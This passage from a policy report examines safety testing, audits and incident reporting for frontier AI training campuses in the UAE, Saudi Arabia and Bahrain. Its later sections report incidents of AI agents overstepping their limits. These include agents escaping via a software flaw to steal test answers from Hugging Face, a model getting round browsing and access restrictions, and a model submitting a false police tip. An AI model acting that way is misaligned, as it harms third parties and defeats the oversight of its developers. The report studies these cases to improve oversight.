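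This is encouraging evidence that a Gulf government will accept foreign inspectors at a project it takes national pride in. The UAE also set up a nuclear regulator in 2009, led by a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator oversees a state-owned operator and did not license the first reactor until 2020, about three years after the reactor was originally due to start up.

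But AI inspectors would have no agreed method for the most important part of their job. Nuclear inspectors measure material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a bomb might be made, and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. AI inspectors could account for computing time in a similar way. The example campus offers 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32 million. If the records left 5 percent of the chip-hours unexplained, a tenant could secretly use 3.6 million a month and complete such a run in about nine months.

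Like a cloud operator's records, these accounts would not show whether the model was dangerous. Laboratories test for dangerous abilities in different ways, and one team may miss an ability that a more skilled or patient team finds a week later. There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA that both the US and UAE governments already trust to send testers.

The right of return is weaker for AI too. A government can send back chips and confirm that they have left. If it also had to return the models trained on those chips, nobody could be sure it hadn't kept a copy. Buying back the hardware on the example campus would cost up to $4 billion, at an illustrative $40,000 a chip, and might still leave the dangerous model in the host country.

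The UAE also gave up less in 2009 than an AI agreement might require. It agreed not to enrich uranium, but it had no enrichment plants and could buy fuel abroad. Training advanced models, however, is among the main reasons it wants a campus. An agreement that banned Emirati companies from training frontier models would therefore be very hard to negotiate, while one that allowed the training but required tests might be acceptable.

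### Sovereignty objections and replies

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that the Emirati officials its scholars met in the country in late 2024 accepted the security reasons for controlling chip exports but were frustrated by how Washington applied the controls and by the group of countries in which it had placed the UAE. The July 2026 rule has since dealt with the classification, but a new safety condition could look like a partial reversal of that improvement.

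*The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of Gulf AI strategies, makes the objection more broadly. G42 obtained advanced chips only after accepting conditions under which building supposedly sovereign infrastructure required American permission. The conditions were also unequal, since G42 had to end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies, while Saudi Arabia received chips and kept Huawei in its 5G network.

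A clause in the nuclear agreement partly addresses the complaint about inequality. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favorable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If a neighbor gets a better deal, the United States must disclose the improved terms on request, as far as its laws and agreements permit, and discuss an amendment, though it doesn't have to grant one. An AI agreement could include a similar clause but make the adjustment automatic, which would also reassure the UAE that Saudi Arabia couldn't attract developers by testing less.

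Intrusion into government systems is a more serious concern, because the questions that ministries and state companies put to an AI system can reveal sensitive information. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* gives the example of a national oil company whose queries disclose production forecasts and hedging plans. A Gulf government has good reason to keep safety inspectors away from such queries, but inspectors rarely need them. A tester can examine a copy of the model with invented questions, and the usage records that reveal a large training run contain no conversations. The agreement could make this explicit and put ministries' work on a separate cluster.

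The hardest objection to answer is that the United States would be demanding something its own federal law doesn't require. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, but the federal government can't promise other countries that these laws will last, especially while Congress considers bills to override them.

American officials could reply that the nuclear agreement was also unequal, since the United States enriches uranium and has nuclear weapons. This is only partly convincing, because in 2009 the American government already licensed and inspected its own civilian reactors and had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It was asking the UAE to accept stricter limits within a system that applied in some form to both countries. A fairer offer on AI would have each government require the same tests of every company that trains a frontier model on its territory. That would commit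 Washington to a federal law, which may be the main reason it hasn't made the offer.

A host might accept one-sided terms anyway, because it needs the chips. G42 told the CSIS delegation that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. One senior official said of separating from China in AI that "in that isolated part of our economy, it must be done." But safety would have to compete with other American requests. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes using the chips to obtain limits on investment in Chinese AI and the replacement of Chinese cloud services, but not model tests.

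### Data centers under another country's law

Some Gulf governments have been offering to give up part of their authority over data centers to attract foreign customers. The idea comes from the "data embassy", a data center that one country hosts and another country's law protects. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, to keep copies of its population and land registers safe from attack.

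Bahrain extended the idea to companies. Its *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) places a foreign customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home country if the Bahraini cabinet has approved both that country and the data center. Content includes the "computational results" the customer obtains from the service, which very likely include the weights of a model trained there.

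Saudi Arabia published a broader proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three types of hub, each a data center or a separate part of one. The table compares them with Bahrain's law.

| | Whose law covers the files | Who could enforce safety duties | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
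| Bahrain, 2018 law | The customer's home country | That country, with help from Bahraini courts | Remove a country or data center from the approved list |
| Saudi private hub, for a foreign government | The guest country | The guest government | End the agreement |
| Saudi extended hub, run by a foreign operator | The guest country | The guest government, which guarantees the operator's compliance | End the agreement |
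| Saudi virtual hub, run by a service provider | A country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | That country | End the arrangement, or act against content that may harm any state |

The Saudi draft has apparently not become law. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, a year after the consultation closed, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also reports that the kingdom has not enacted it. The cabinet has not yet chosen the authority that would apply it. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* names the communications regulator and the national data and AI authority as candidates.

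If the example campus were in Bahrain, the American tenant's model would be under American jurisdiction. An American court could order the operator to preserve or disclose the tenant's test records, and once the order was final, a Bahraini judge would enforce it. This would help an American regulator, which would otherwise depend on diplomacy. But the law doesn't specifically mention orders to stop a training run, so a regulator might have to send those to the developer's headquarters.

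The host would lose much of its ability to check the tenant. A Bahraini safety regulator could still inspect the building and the power supply, but it would struggle to demand access to an American tenant's model weights. The United States would have that authority, but until Congress requires tests, the tenant's duties in a hub would mostly be those it already has under state law.

The host-state tenant would not be a foreign customer, so local law would still apply to its model. In Saudi Arabia, there would be very little to enforce, because CMS finds no AI-specific law there and no announced plan to pass one.

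Under the virtual hub model, a foreign tenant incorporated in a country without any AI safety law could also choose that country's law to govern its content. The Saudi government could refuse to approve the arrangement, or act later if it reasonably believed that the content might harm another state. The power to act later resembles the due-care duty, but officials would have trouble knowing when to use it because they had given up access to the tenant's files.

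If a host removes a country from Bahrain's list or ends a Saudi hub, the old rules still apply for 120 days so that customers can move their data. The American tenant on the example campus could complete six training runs of 10^26 operations in that time, since each takes about 18 days. A hub agreement should therefore let the host pause new training immediately while giving the tenant time to retrieve its files.

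Governments could write safety duties into these agreements from the start. According to ComplexDiscovery, a framework for digital embassies published in May 2026 by the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain calls for independent audits, incident response plans, and AI safety evaluations scaled to the sensitivity of the work. The extended hub is especially well suited to such duties because the guest government must already guarantee that its operator follows the relevant laws, and Washington could add the evaluations to that guarantee.

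These laws also weaken the sovereignty objection. A government that offers to let foreign law govern computers on its soil in exchange for investment can't easily argue that any foreign role in safety is unacceptable. Saudi Arabia may also have wanted restricted American chips. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the draft law to help the country obtain them.

### Holding a state to its promise

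American courts could do little if a host government broke its promise. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a foreign government is immune from lawsuits in the United States unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to a campus covers commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Renting out chips is commercial, so an American tenant might be able to sue a state-owned landlord for breaking a lease. But the tenant could not sue the host government for failing to send inspectors, because inspecting chips is an act of government.

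Immunity would protect some host-state companies too. The act covers a company if the foreign state directly owns most of its shares, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that owning it through another company is not enough. Lawyers could dispute whether Humain qualifies, because it belongs to a sovereign wealth fund and a state oil company. Even a company that qualifies can be sued over its commercial dealings, and a government can waive immunity in advance by contract or treaty. Gulf governments may waive it for a lease, but they are less likely to let a foreign judge decide whether their regulator did its job.

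The remaining remedies are diplomatic. Washington can complain, suspend cooperation or withhold chips, but it may decide not to, because it also wants Gulf investment, military bases and help with Iran. An official who discovers a skipped safety test in Abu Dhabi would have to persuade colleagues that it matters more than all of these interests. This makes the automatic restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose attractive, at least in theory.

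The host's role as both owner and regulator makes violations harder to detect. G42's separation from China shows how a company can formally keep a promise while leaving doubt about whether it served its purpose. G42 sold its Chinese investments, but CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that they went to Lunate, a new investment company that the same national security adviser oversees. G42 clearly did part of what Washington wanted, since Microsoft employees saw Huawei equipment being removed from its data centers. Outsiders have more reason to doubt the parts they could not observe.

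A host government's promise to test models would mostly be hard for outsiders to verify. They can't tell from a certificate whether a government laboratory spent three months trying to make a model misbehave or approved it in an afternoon. An agreement would therefore have to let someone from outside the host state repeat a sample of the tests.

### Who in the Gulf could test a model

Saudi Arabia has several public bodies that could help enforce safety rules, though none has an established role in testing frontier models. The Saudi Data and AI Authority leads national strategy and enforces the data protection law. The National Cybersecurity Authority and the communications regulator have more relevant experience, since CMS describes them as active in compliance checks and incident response. Those two could probably inspect a campus's security within months.

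Saudi Arabia produced many new AI policies in 2026, including a national AI risk management framework and draft guidelines on AI cybersecurity (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, 2026). Elshaeri's *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (2026) reported on the effort in September. According to CMS, however, the Saudi authority's AI frameworks are not binding unless another law gives them force. The cabinet also approved a legal framework for an international center for AI research and ethics. The center's work includes research, training and policy advice, but not model testing (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*).

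The UAE has more of the necessary technical skill, because people who can train a large model can usually learn to test one, and the organizations behind Falcon and K2 Think have trained several. The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to assess their frontier models for severe risks. But a regulator would need to check these same organizations' models, and no separate Emirati body appears to have a public mandate to do so.

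Funding a public testing laboratory would be easier for the host than staffing it. Reserving 1,000 of the example campus's chips for the laboratory would cost about $26 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, a small sum next to the cost of the campus. Hiring would take longer, but the UAE has already recruited experienced foreigners to its nuclear regulator, which supervises a state-owned company.

A Gulf laboratory could not run some tests, however much money it had. A tester has to know the right answers to judge whether a model gives accurate help with nuclear weapons, and American law keeps many of those answers secret. The 2009 agreement also forbids the transfer of such data to the UAE. The laboratory could still test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or whether its refusals are easy to remove, but it would have to rely on testers from a country that already has nuclear weapons for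 the nuclear tests.

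## Assigning the safety tests

No party on the example campus could do all the safety testing, because the American developer controls access to the model and the landlord controls access to the server halls. A rule requiring any one party to "ensure safety testing" would include work that party can't do, so it makes sense to split the testing into separate jobs and decide who is responsible for each.

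### Five jobs and who should answer for them

A notice of a large training run gives a government advance information about who will train a model, on how many chips and for how long. The tenant knows this from its own plans, and the operator knows most of it from the lease. The operator should be responsible for the notice because it is the only American company that deals with both tenants. Each tenant would declare its plans to the operator, which would file the notice and check the declaration against its usage records.

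Each developer that rents computing in a data center should be responsible for testing its own models for dangerous abilities, because only the company that trained a model has everything the tests need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the voluntary policies of twelve companies and finds that the threats they most often address are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Testing for such abilities requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, access to the model's raw reasoning, and specialists who know how people grow pathogens or break into networks.

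A law can require a developer to run certain tests by certain dates and disclose its methods, but it can't yet set a reliable pass mark for every danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because researchers have no settled way to measure it. This is a good reason to make developers show their evidence as well as their conclusions.

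Safeguards need to be tested on the finished product, including its filters, monitoring and account rules. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the host-state company offers the American tenant's model to ministries through its own chat service, with its own filters, the developer's earlier tests no longer describe what the ministries are using. The company that runs the service should therefore be responsible for testing it.

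The developer should also be responsible for testing a model before internal use, because the developer has the unfinished versions and decides what its engineers and AI agents may do with them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks. A model already in internal use might start an unauthorized copy of itself or sabotage the training of its successor. Suppose the American tenant finishes training a model on day 18, gives it to its engineers on day 20 and releases it on day 140. A test on day 130 could protect the public, but it would come after 110 days of internal use.

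Security audits are the hardest to assign. Brookings lists theft, sabotage and covert access as ways an intruder could compromise a site, and each could involve both building access and login credentials. Different companies control these, so separate audits could easily miss a drive that an administrator forgot to wipe and a repair technician carried out.

The operator should hire one outside auditor for the whole site. It can't force the landlord to let the auditor in, so its duty should be one it can perform alone, such as obtaining a satisfactory audit every year or refusing to rent out chips for frontier training. The host government would separately promise to let the auditor into the country and the building.

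The table applies this division to the example campus.

| Job | Access it needs | Who has the access | Who should answer for it | Possible away from the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Leases, training plans, usage records | Tenants and operator | US cloud operator | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Model without refusals, raw reasoning, specialists | Each tenant, for its own model | Each tenant | Yes |
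| Tests of safeguards | Finished product with filters and monitoring | Whoever offers the model to users | The same company | Yes |
| Checks before internal use | Unfinished versions, staff permissions, agents' logs | Each tenant | Each tenant | Mostly |
| Audit of computer security | Network, administrator accounts, storage, encryption keys | Operator, and the American tenant for its keys | US cloud operator | Partly |
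| Audit of physical security | Halls, guards, repair logs, discarded drives | Landlord | US cloud operator for the audit, host government for entry | No |

### What testers can do from a distance

Testing a model takes far less computing than training it. A team using 200 chips for two weeks would use 67,200 chip-hours, about 0.2 percent of what a training run of 10^26 operations takes. The American tenant of a Gulf data center could copy its model's weights to the United States in under half an hour on a fast connection and run the tests in an ordinary data center in Texas. Its testers may not need the copy, since they can query the model in the Gulf remotely from San Francisco.

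The host could still interfere by cutting the connection or banning the export of the weights. But either step would stop the American tenant from using its own model, and other foreign customers would notice. The tenant could also send a copy of the unfinished model to the US every few days, so it would lose only the latest part of the run in a sudden ban. The host therefore has little power to prevent tests of an American model unless it is willing to lose the customer.

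With the host-state tenant, the same tests are technically just as easy to run, but the host loses no rent if it refuses to let outsiders run them.

Security auditors have to inspect the site in person. Cameras and remote sensors help, but the landlord's staff decide where the cameras point. Checking a random sample of racks is manageable. Some of Nvidia's systems hold 72 chips in a rack, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. If someone has tampered with 14 of them, an auditor who opens 200 racks at random has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. At five minutes a rack, that takes about 17 hours. But if the landlord closes one hall for maintenance and all 14 racks are in it, the auditor cannot find any of them.

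The host has many quieter ways to obstruct an audit, such as delaying visas or suddenly declaring part of the building a military zone. Auditors who already live in the country and hold long visas would be harder to delay. An AI agreement could also copy the 2009 nuclear agreement's ban on unreasonably refusing inspectors.

### Who could check the results

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious American body to check a developer's tests. The administration has apparently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It can work with government experts who know the nuclear secrets that some tests require. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report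 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A Gulf government could reasonably fear that findings about its company's model would come up in the next negotiation over chips.

The center also depends on cooperation because President Trump's June order left early access to models voluntary. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Host governments that wanted to adopt the framework in their own law therefore had no public text to work from.

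The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, might be easier for a Gulf host to accept because Britain doesn't control the supply of Nvidia chips. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before the models were released. Britain also has nuclear weapons, so its testers could check models for nuclear weapons risks, which a Gulf laboratory can't do. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and a host that worries about American intelligence agencies may worry almost as much about British ones.

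Outside evaluators are the remaining option, and developers have begun giving them access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published terms for evaluators who work inside their offices.

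### The evaluators' terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within those categories.

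METR published its first results under these terms in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was evidently free to publish this awkward conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

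A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A Gulf regulator that asked an American tenant for a full report would probably get the same answer, unless its law or the lease entitled it to more.

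OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

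Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

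Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Every new model on a campus is internal-only at first, so under a similar term the public would not learn of a danger that evaluators found between training and release. Two other terms partly make up for this. Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. The equivalent for a campus might be to give the full report to both governments and a redacted one to the public.

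Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but insists that they fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right.

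Neither company's program appears to extend to a foreign data center. The evaluators work in the developer's offices, where they can study models, records and staff. Their location hardly affects tests of the American tenant's model, because the model and the records can be sent to them. But an evaluator in San Francisco would not learn that repair technicians at the example campus share one entry badge. A developer could partly fix this by giving its evaluators every audit of the sites it rents and the right to join the auditors' visits. The host-state tenant would need its own agreement.

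### When China refused American inspectors

A dispute over audit inspections offers some evidence on whether the United States can get inspectors into a country that doesn't want them. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including audit firms based abroad. China kept the board's inspectors out for well over a decade, while Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York. The Chinese government argued that audit papers could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would violate its sovereignty.

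In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $310 million in sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

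In December 2021 the board formally determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The following August, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete audit papers and interview staff. More than 30 board employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, examining eight audits by two firms. The board announced in December 2022 that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

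China had resisted ordinary negotiation for much longer, but it gave way 20 months after the act became law. The threat was credible partly because the ban was automatic, so no official could trade it away for help on another issue. The ban also needed no Chinese cooperation, since the exchanges were in the United States. More than 200 Chinese companies stood to lose their listings.

The US government has similar leverage over a campus because it can refuse it replacement chips without sending anyone abroad. The exemption for G42 and Core42 resembles the delisting deadline because it expires in April 2027 unless officials act. But officials can renew the exemption, while the SEC could not waive the trading ban.

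Refusing chips would also work more slowly. The 100,000 chips already on the example campus would keep running, and in three years the host-state tenant could complete about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations on its quarter of them. The sanction would also hurt the American tenant, which would probably lobby against it. Some American banks and investors disliked the delisting of Chinese companies such as Luckin Coffee, but American developers did not rely on Luckin Coffee for computing power.

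The access the board won is only a partial precedent. Its inspectors worked in Hong Kong and received papers from the mainland. Usage records and test results could be sent in the same way, but inspecting a server hall requires a visit. Companies could also avoid inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-controlled companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, though they cited costs. A host that disliked inspections could similarly move its most sensitive training to a cluster that no audit agreement covers.

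### A model that no US law reaches

Suppose the host-state tenant spends 53 days training a frontier model that it will offer only to its own country's ministries, where the American safety laws do not apply.

If only developers have duties, people outside the country may never learn that the model exists. The tenant may still test it voluntarily. G42, for example, has published a safety policy, and it is one of only six companies whose policies METR found to contain all nine elements it looked for, including conditions for halting development. The policy covers biological and cyber threats but not AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover.

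A safety policy may cover every expected topic and still commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Promises were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, but an outsider relying on such a policy would have few specific commitments to hold the tenant to.

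If the operator has the duties, Washington gets a notice before the run begins. The operator could also require a test report before letting the run continue, but only while the tenant still needed the chips. If the test took place around day 26, with half the training done, the operator could still stop the rest. By day 53, when training ends, the tenant could copy the weights to the campus across the road and ignore the operator.

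The half-trained model might pass a test that the finished one would fail, so the tenant would have to test again at the end of training, when the operator has less power over the tenant. The landlord could also dismiss the operator on day 27, and the training run would probably continue.

If the host government has the duties, its law covers both campuses, so the tenant can't avoid that law by moving the weights from one to the other. A capable and independent regulator could approve the test plan in advance, run its own tests and keep ministries from using the model until the tests were complete. A weaker regulator might sign a certificate after very little testing.

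An agreement could let foreign evaluators repeat a sample of the tests in a room on the campus, so that the model never left the tenant's storage. The evaluators' questions would need protection too, because a tenant that recorded them could train its next model to pass, and a list of what foreign experts ask about pathogens might itself be dangerous. The parties could run the questions on a sealed machine and then wipe it in front of both sides.

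For this model, the operator's notice and the host's law would work best together. The notice gives outsiders a date and a size to compare with the host's test report, and the host's law requires someone to write that report.

### Signs that an assignment is failing

A test report may describe an earlier version of the model. Reviewers can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the fingerprint in the report differs from the fingerprint of the model in use, the tenant should explain what changed. Reviewers can also check usage records for heavy computing after the test. Suppose the tenant tested its model on day 40 and then used another 5 million chip-hours on it. That is about a sixth of a training run of 10^26 operations, enough to make the old results doubtful.

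Auditors may complete every visit without seeing much. It is a bad sign if they always tour the same hall, give two weeks' notice or wait longer for visas than the landlord's other visitors. Their reports should list the rooms they asked to enter but couldn't, just as Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused.

Two parties may each assume that the other is doing a job. To check, a reviewer can ask the landlord and the operator separately who destroys failed drives. If each names the other, nobody is destroying them. The reviewer can also ask the American tenant and the operator separately who watches for very large files leaving storage. Both questions are worth repeating whenever a contract or a tenant changes.

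A first audit that finds no problems should also raise suspicion. The accounting board found serious problems in seven of the first eight audits it examined, all at experienced, well-known firms. An auditor who spends a week at a new campus of 100,000 chips and finds nothing wrong may have seen only what the landlord wanted to show.

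## Assigning the incident reports

Even careful tests and audits will miss some failures, so someone has to tell a government when one happens. The company that notices a failure first often can't explain it. On the example campus, the operator might see a strange burst of traffic within hours, but only the tenant can work out what its model was doing. Assigning reporting duties should therefore start with who is likely to notice each kind of incident.

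### Who notices first

The clearest evidence of harmful model behavior is in the developer's logs, which record each step an AI agent takes. The developer should therefore notice it first, but in 2026 outsiders sometimes did. In July, according to the legal research institute LawAI, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, days before OpenAI did, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours.

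In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that during its cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unapproved actions affecting real people and organizations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was running the model, so it saw the behavior before the developer did.

The operator is the party most likely to notice model files being stolen over the network, because it keeps the network logs. But it may not know whether a 2-terabyte file contained model weights or a backup of other data. If a thief takes a drive instead, the landlord's repair technicians might notice, but only if someone counts the drives. A thief with a tenant's password could copy the weights slowly over two days and might go unnoticed.

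Who notices misuse depends on who runs the model. A developer that offers its model as an online service can check customers' requests for signs of crime. In September 2025, Anthropic used such checks to discover that a group it linked to the Chinese government was using Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and it disclosed this two months later. But if a developer gives a host-state ministry a copy of the weights to run on the ministry's own cluster, it can't see those requests. Victims may then be the first to notice, and their complaints will often go to the cloud operator because it usually holds the internet addresses the attack came from.

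### The drone strikes of March 2026

When a drone hits a data center, everyone on site notices, but outsiders may wait much longer for an explanation. According to Amazon's public status page, "objects" struck one of its data centers in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, causing sparks and a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that customers were already noticing outages, but that Amazon did not confirm an attack. The local fire department had cut the power, and Amazon was waiting for permission to restore it.

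Amazon first blamed drones in a post at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on March 2, almost 36 hours after the impact. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, published by w.media, reproduces the post. Drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking close to it.

Three weeks later, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again. Reuters reported the disruption first, and Amazon then confirmed it but did not confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that on March 24 the status page still showed an update from March 3.

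The attacker and one important customer also had information to disclose. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its work.

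Thirty-six hours is a reasonable time to establish the cause of an explosion during a war. Amazon told customers that their services were down and that they should move elsewhere, which was mainly what they needed to know. If frontier model weights had been in the building, a safety regulator would also have wanted to know whether the locks and cameras still worked, who had entered with the fire crew, and whether anyone had counted the drives. The American frontier safety laws would not have required Amazon to answer, because they put reporting duties on developers and no model had failed.

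After a fire, an operator can report that its access controls are down before it knows what caused the fire. On a campus that holds frontier model weights, it should send that short notice within hours and explain the cause later.

### How late a developer can notice

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described mistakes by its own models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but briefed the White House and notified each agency.

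In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic forbade it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but did not forbid it to submit forms. On July 18, the model told the Philadelphia police through a public tip form that it might have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder.

Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on October 8. The company took 72 days to notice the tip and about nine more to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". However, their website had marked the tip as spam, and they learned about it only when Anthropic called, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude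 AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Most reporting deadlines would have affected only the nine days between discovery and the report, not the 72 days before discovery. The report would have met California's 15-day limit, while a 72-hour limit would have required it six days sooner. California's statute counts the 15 days from discovery, although a California State Assembly analysis described them as running from the incident itself, which would have made a report due on August 2. In any case, the tip was far too minor to count as a critical safety incident.

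Even a determined search can miss a serious incident. After learning that Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic says its staff came across them while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity.

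Anthropic deserves some credit for looking this thoroughly and publishing what it found, since no law appears to have required it. Other developers may look less thoroughly or disclose less. During a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites, and Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a September report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny cites.

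A deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer little reason to search its logs promptly. A safety law could fix this by requiring developers to review their agents' internet activity every week. With a weekly review and a 72-hour reporting deadline, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the tip by July 28, 71 days earlier than they did, if the review had identified the problem. The American tenant on the example campus could do this review from San Francisco because its staff can read the logs remotely.

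### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

Existing rules set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents. According to CSIS, New York has a single limit of 72 hours, while California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models set shorter limits for more urgent incidents. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it meets the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

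| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, ordinary critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction |
| New York | Developer learns of the incident, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one happened | 72 hours | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
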